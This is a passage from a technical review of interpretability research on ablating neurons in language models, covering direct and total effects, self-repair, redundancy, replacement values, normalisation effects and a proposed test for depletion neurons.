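An average over all text can also hide effects that cancel. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) zeroed five neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that push predictions towards words such as "the" and "and". Perplexity rose by only 0.2% overall, but the effect varied with how many of seven other neurons, which Balogh calls consensus neurons, were firing. Perplexity rose by 2.4% at positions where few of them were firing and fell by 0.4% where most were.

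Averaging over a kind of context avoids this, provided researchers choose the contexts before looking at the effects. Otherwise, they can find some group of contexts in which almost any neuron seems to matter.

### Large effects and helpful effects

Lowering the probability of "again" from 0.30 to 0.087 can improve or worsen the model's predictions. If "again" comes next, the loss rises by 1.23. If something else comes next, that token has become 1.3 times as likely, so the loss falls by 0.27. The neuron therefore helps on average only if "again" follows in fewer than about 18% of these contexts, a condition that a suppression neuron should meet if it corrects overconfidence.

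Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* separates these two questions. It calls the size of a weight's effect on the output its effectiveness, and the average rise in loss when one removes the weight its helpfulness. Effectiveness is an approximation to the KL divergence. For a weight that acts directly on the logits, with effects $\delta$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)\big]$$

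where the variance weights each token by its probability. For the neuron above, this gives 0.24 at a probability of 0.30 and 0.001 at a probability of 0.001, reasonably close to the exact values.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million "virtual weights", each of which gives the direct influence of one unit on another, such as that of the input token "IN" on the logit of a possible next token. The largest weight from "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. The researchers call such weights interference weights and attribute them to many connections sharing a small residual stream. The "utions" weight has about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the most effective weights from "IN".

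Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Both helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Sorting by effectiveness brings helpful weights to the top, along with some harmful ones. For example, one unit that responds to the ends of French words had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens. Sorting moved these down, though some harmful weights remained.

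The dot product $w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t$ of a neuron and a token is the same kind of number as these virtual weights. So a token can be near the top of a neuron's output list by accident, even if the neuron never fires where that token is a plausible next word. This could explain some of the mixed lists in the case studies. However, the percentages don't carry over to neurons in OLMo-7B, because the small model has no normalisation and the researchers replaced its neurons with the features of an auxiliary network.

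### When later components erase the output

The direct effect assumes that whatever a component writes is still in the stream at the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, showed how badly this can fail in GELU-4L, a four-layer ungated transformer. The component they followed is an attention head in the first layer, not a neuron. They measured how much of its output $b$ remained in the stream $r$ after each later step:

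$$\frac{r \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

This ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. It stayed close to 1 until the attention heads of the third layer, where it fell to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output.

To test whether these heads were reacting to the first head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the input the later heads use to compute what they write, without changing the stream. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the later heads reading the earlier output.

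Measured by direct effect, the first head seemed to favour certain tokens, such as "bottom" in a sentence about a cupboard ("either on the top or on the"). Its direct effect on "bottom" hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues gave it input from unrelated text, so the sentence wasn't determining which of "top" and "bottom" it favoured. On ordinary samples, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to the difference between the two leading tokens.

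Depletion neurons could cause the same problem. Suppose an early neuron adds 1.0 to the logit of "again", and a later depletion neuron removes 60% of any existing support for it. Their direct effects are +1.0 and −0.6, but removing the early neuron lowers the final logit by only 0.4, because the depletion neuron then has nothing to remove. Looking only at direct effects would miss that the two neurons largely cancel each other. For a similar reason, Oh and colleagues compared each neuron's vocabulary projection with the result of removing the neuron.

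### Self-repair and redundancy

In this example, ablating the early neuron weakens the token's prediction less than the neuron's direct effect suggests. Later components change their output and partly compensate for the missing neuron, an effect researchers call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described it after removing whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads in several families of models and found that the compensation was usually incomplete, varied a lot from prompt to prompt and sometimes overshot. They traced part of it to the final normalisation and part to small sets of neurons that erase less when the head's output is missing.

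One would expect that last mechanism from depletion neurons, but whether these neurons have opposed input and output weights is a separate question. It also means that a small total effect doesn't show that a neuron does little in an ordinary run.

Redundancy can look the same, but it requires no change in response to the ablation, because the remaining neurons already do enough. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B. After "an", six neurons in six different layers promote words that start with a vowel. Zeroing all six changed the model's predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons had almost no effect.

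They then tested every subset of the six on 100 prompts, with nearly all other MLP neurons in those layers switched off. With all six in place, the mean divergence from the normal prediction was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so someone who ablated them only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. But removing the two most important raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20.

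By contrast, in a group of seven neurons that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Choosing the replacement value

Setting a neuron's activation to zero is simple, but the neuron may never take that value in practice. The later layers then receive an input unlike any in training, which causes some of the damage. Replacing the activation with its mean often keeps it closer to normal. Resampling replaces it with the neuron's activation from another text.

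The choice of replacement value matters a lot. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced a randomly chosen half of the attention units in Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 48% with zero, 50% with the mean, and 51% with the most common value, which they call the peak. Resampling from unrelated text or random tokens reduced it to between 18% and 27%. Attention units have no activation function, and most of their activations are centred on zero, so zero may be a worse replacement for some MLP neurons than for these units.

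Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, and the neuron adds half its activation to the logit of "again". Compared with an activation of zero, it raises the logit by 2 to 3 in every context. Compared with its mean activation of 5, it lowers the logit by up to 0.5 in some contexts and raises it by up to 0.5 in others. Comparing with the mean leaves out the constant part of the neuron's output, which usually makes it more useful than comparing with zero for deciding whether a neuron responds to a token.

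Mean ablation has a drawback for the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B. The neuron's activation is negative at more than two thirds of positions. If its mean activation is also negative, the ablated neuron slightly suppresses "again" at every position, including those where it normally promotes the word.

Shilov and colleagues handled the problem of constant outputs differently. They found 17 neurons that were among the five most influential in their layer on more than a fifth of all prompts, and left these "always on" neurons untouched when they switched off the rest of a layer.

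### The final normalisation

Ablation also changes the length of the final stream, and therefore every logit. For a neuron in the last layer, the total effect under zero ablation is exactly

$$T_t = \frac{a\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t)}{s'} + (u_t \cdot x_{\text{final}})\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s'}\right)$$

where $s'$ is the scale without the neuron. The first term is nearly the direct effect. The second can be large even if the neuron writes nothing along the token's direction.

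For example, suppose $s$ is 4 with the neuron and 3.9 without it, and the token's logit is 12 with the neuron. The neuron shrinks all logits by the same 2.5%, as an entropy neuron does, so removing it raises this logit to 12.31. That rise of 0.31 could be mistaken for evidence that the neuron suppresses this token in particular. Comparing the neuron's effect with $s$ free and with $s$ fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did for entropy neurons, separates the two terms.

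### Small groups that control a prediction

In much of the intervention work on neurons, researchers start with a behaviour and look for the neurons responsible for it. Arora and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons with a gradient method, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons with their means.

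The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb form with about 200 neurons intact, and lost nearly all of it when only those 200 were replaced. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look far less efficient because they used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. With the same ranking method, circuits built from those entries were about 100 times as large.

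On a second task, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps of a question, such as going from a city to its state. They could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

Shilov and colleagues recorded the most influential neurons in each layer for ten million prompts, without choosing the behaviours in advance. They then looked for neurons that repeatedly occurred together and tested the resulting groups on new prompts. Of the groups that a language model then labelled, 19.5% suppress particular tokens. Token-level groups of this kind are concentrated in the latest layers they searched.

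One of these groups consists of two neurons in layer 29 that lower the score of "fraction" and related tokens. After "we could conceivably give", the model assigns "fractions" a probability of 0.21 with the two neurons and 0.74 without them. The neurons lower the log odds of "fractions" by about 2.4 in this context. This is good evidence that neurons in a gated model can strongly suppress a token where it would otherwise be likely. The weights alone couldn't establish this.

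The example doesn't show depletion, because it doesn't establish whether support for "fraction" is what activates the two neurons. It is also one of the paper's illustrations, so it doesn't show the average effect. Shilov and colleagues left out the last two layers, where they found the influence less concentrated in a few neurons. Overall, their groups explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% for a random baseline.

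### Can weights predict which neurons matter?

These studies choose neurons by their influence on predictions. Gerstner and Schütze instead classify neurons by their weights, so ablation is needed to check whether a group chosen this way has the expected effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) offers an encouraging example. It ranked GPT-2's neurons by how strongly their weights connect them to five induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text, and then replaced the top neurons' activations with their means.

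The top 1,000 neurons, 2.7% of the total, accounted for 19.5% of the model's advantage on repeated text. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer accounted for 0.1%, and the highest share among five such sets was 0.9%. But the top 100 neurons accounted for less than 1%, so testing a small sample of a class of neurons can miss an effect of the whole class.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used an even stricter control in a transformer that solves number puzzles. On 1,000 boards where two cells each had only one possible digit, it ablated the final-layer neurons associated with one of those cells. The logit of the right digit for that cell fell by 11.4, while the logit of the right digit for the other cell rose by 0.66. Both changes come from the same board and the same run, so general damage to the model can't explain the difference.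 Such clean pairs are less common in language models, but one could compare a neuron's target token with another plausible next word in the same sentence.

The evidence on universal neurons, those with a close counterpart in another copy of the model, is harder to interpret. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used five existing copies of GPT-2 Small and zeroed the universal neurons, about 5% of the total. This changed the predictions much more than zeroing the other neurons did, and the effect was by far the strongest in the first layer.

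The paper describes the comparison group as all non-universal neurons and reports that removing them changed little. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 hardly needs 95% of its MLP neurons, which is difficult to believe. The result is also weak evidence about prediction and suppression neurons, because Nandan and colleagues ablated all universal neurons together or one layer at a time. Gurnee and colleagues found prediction and suppression neurons among the universal neurons in later layers.

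### A neuron that signals without controlling

A neuron can be an excellent indicator of what a layer is doing and still have almost no effect. Balogh describes neuron N2123 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, which fires strongly at 11.3% of positions, often on word fragments, where the model's next-token predictions are very uncertain. A group of other neurons also becomes active at these positions. Balogh describes this as a small program with an "exception" path, which N2123 appears to switch on.

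Zeroing N2123 changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. Even if the whole change fell on the positions where the neuron fires strongly, perplexity there would rise by less than 1%. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since four other neurons fire at nearly the same positions and also push towards common function words. But zeroing all five raised overall perplexity by only 0.2%, although they account for 54% of the size of the layer's output on this path.

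Ten other neurons, which mostly suppress wrong candidate tokens, account for 23% of the output's size. Zeroing them raised perplexity by 1.3%, about six times as much. In the last layer of this ungated model, suppression matters more than you would expect from its size, and the length of a neuron's output vector is a poor guide to its effect.

Gradient methods can also mislead here. For 20 factual prompts, Balogh zeroed the 20 neurons that such a method identified as most important for the answer. The probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points on average, so the neurons did influence the answer, but by making it less likely.

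The choice of outcome can even reverse a conclusion. At positions where all seven consensus neurons fire, the last MLP layer moved 7,674 correct tokens into first place and displaced 3,530, which is a clear gain in accuracy. Yet it lowered the average probability of the correct token by 0.020. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), a companion paper, removed the layer and found that perplexity rose by 10.1% at full consensus and by 43.3% where none of the seven agreed. So the layer helps by accuracy and perplexity, and harms by average probability. (The two papers seem to count consensus differently, so the positions may not match exactly.)

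### Neurons that oppose their layer or their input

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, score neurons by whether they support or oppose the combined output of their own layer. If $\hat d$ is the direction of that output, scaled to length 1, a neuron's score in one context is

$$e = a\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot \hat d)$$

The scores of all neurons in a layer add up to the length of the layer's output. A positive score means the neuron pushes in the direction of that output, and a negative score means it pushes against it. RACE averages the scores over many texts of one kind, such as computer code, and favours neurons that consistently push in the output's direction. When Wang and colleagues suppressed the top-ranked neurons in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the damage was more specific to the chosen kind of text than when they used gradient-based rankings.

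The score compares a neuron's contribution with its layer's output rather than with the stream, so a negative score doesn't necessarily mean depletion. Suppose the stream has a "review" component of 3 and the layer as a whole writes −1 in that direction. A depletion neuron that contributes −0.5 has the same sign as the layer's output and scores +0.5, while an enrichment neuron that contributes +0.2 scores −0.2. If most of a layer writes against the stream, as Oh and colleagues found for ungated models, its depletion neurons will mostly have positive scores.

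Oh and colleagues come closest to intervening on depletion itself. Besides flipping opposed output vectors in trained models, they stopped training at one of four points, shuffled the output vectors among the neurons of a layer, and resumed training. The output vectors then changed to fit their new input vectors, while the input vectors changed little. Training therefore actively maintains the relation between what a neuron reads and what it writes. But these models are ungated, and flipping thousands of vectors at once doesn't show how any one of them affects a particular token.

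In their May 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze said they planned ablations to test their explanation of early enrichment and late depletion. Neither that paper nor their February 2026 GLUScope paper contains these experiments. They would fit most naturally in a follow-up on "weakening neurons" by Gerstner and co-workers, which the GLUScope paper lists under a title that describes these neurons as having "outsize influence". Oh and colleagues cite a 2026 version of the follow-up for its method of sorting neurons by their weights, but don't mention any ablations in it.

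In *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) ablated neurons that respond to a particular kind of fact, such as which company makes a product. Ablating the neurons for car companies had a much stronger effect than ablating those for the broader category. In tests of enrichment and depletion, a class of neurons that mixes several functions can likewise look weak even when its parts have strong effects.

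### A proposed test for depletion

The following proposed test combines methods from the studies above to check whether neurons classified as depletion neurons by their weights also deplete tokens when the model runs.

1. Choose three groups of neurons from one gated model: depletion neurons, suppression neurons, and random neurons from the same layers with similar output norms. For gated neurons, the norm should be the typical length of $a\,w_{\text{out}}$. The length of $w_{\text{out}}$ alone is arbitrary, because doubling $w_{\text{in}}$ and halving $w_{\text{out}}$ changes nothing.
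2. For each neuron, choose target tokens from the weights before looking at any effects. A target's unembedding vector should have a clear dot product with the output vector and with at least one reading vector.
3. Sort contexts by the target's score just before the MLP layer, relative to the vocabulary's average, and by the sign of the gate reading.
4. Ablate the neuron and record the total effect on the target, compared with other plausible tokens in the same context. Do this with zero and with the mean, and with the final scale free and fixed.

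If the neurons of a group affect their targets no more than the random neurons do, the test shows neither depletion nor suppression. Otherwise, the pattern across contexts with an open gate distinguishes the possibilities:

| Neuron's effect where the target was favoured | Neuron's effect where the target was disfavoured | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| lowers it | raises it | depletion |
| raises it | lowers it | enrichment |
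| lowers it | lowers it | plain suppression |
| raises it | raises it | plain promotion |
| lowers it | none | suppression, possibly also depletion |
| none | raises it | promotion, possibly also depletion |

With a slightly negative gate reading, all effects should be weaker. For a given input reading, they should also have the opposite sign.

The last two rows are necessary because some neurons act on one side only. In OLMo-7B, the typical unconditional depletion neurons that count as prediction neurons have gates that open when their tokens are disfavoured, so they should mostly fall in the last row. The formula for a gated neuron's response to extra evidence for a token can separate depletion from plain promotion in that row, using only the weights and the two readings in each context. A neuron is depleting the target if extra support for the target would make it write less of it, and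 only promoting the target if its output would hardly change.

A neuron might also show the depletion pattern in its direct effects but not in its total effects. This would mean that it weakens the token but later layers compensate. The next step would then be to ablate several neurons that target the same token together, as with the six neurons for "an".

Sorting by a token's score works only in later layers, where the unembedding gives a sensible reading of the residual stream. In early layers, one could sort by the residual stream's component along the neuron's input vector and measure how much of that component remains, as Janiak and colleagues did for the attention head.

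Starting with the last layer takes the least compute. No later component can respond to a change there, so the formula with $s$ and $s'$ gives a neuron's exact total effect at a position without a second run. The "again" neuron is in this layer, so recorded states from phrases such as "once again" would be enough to show how much it changes the probability of "again".
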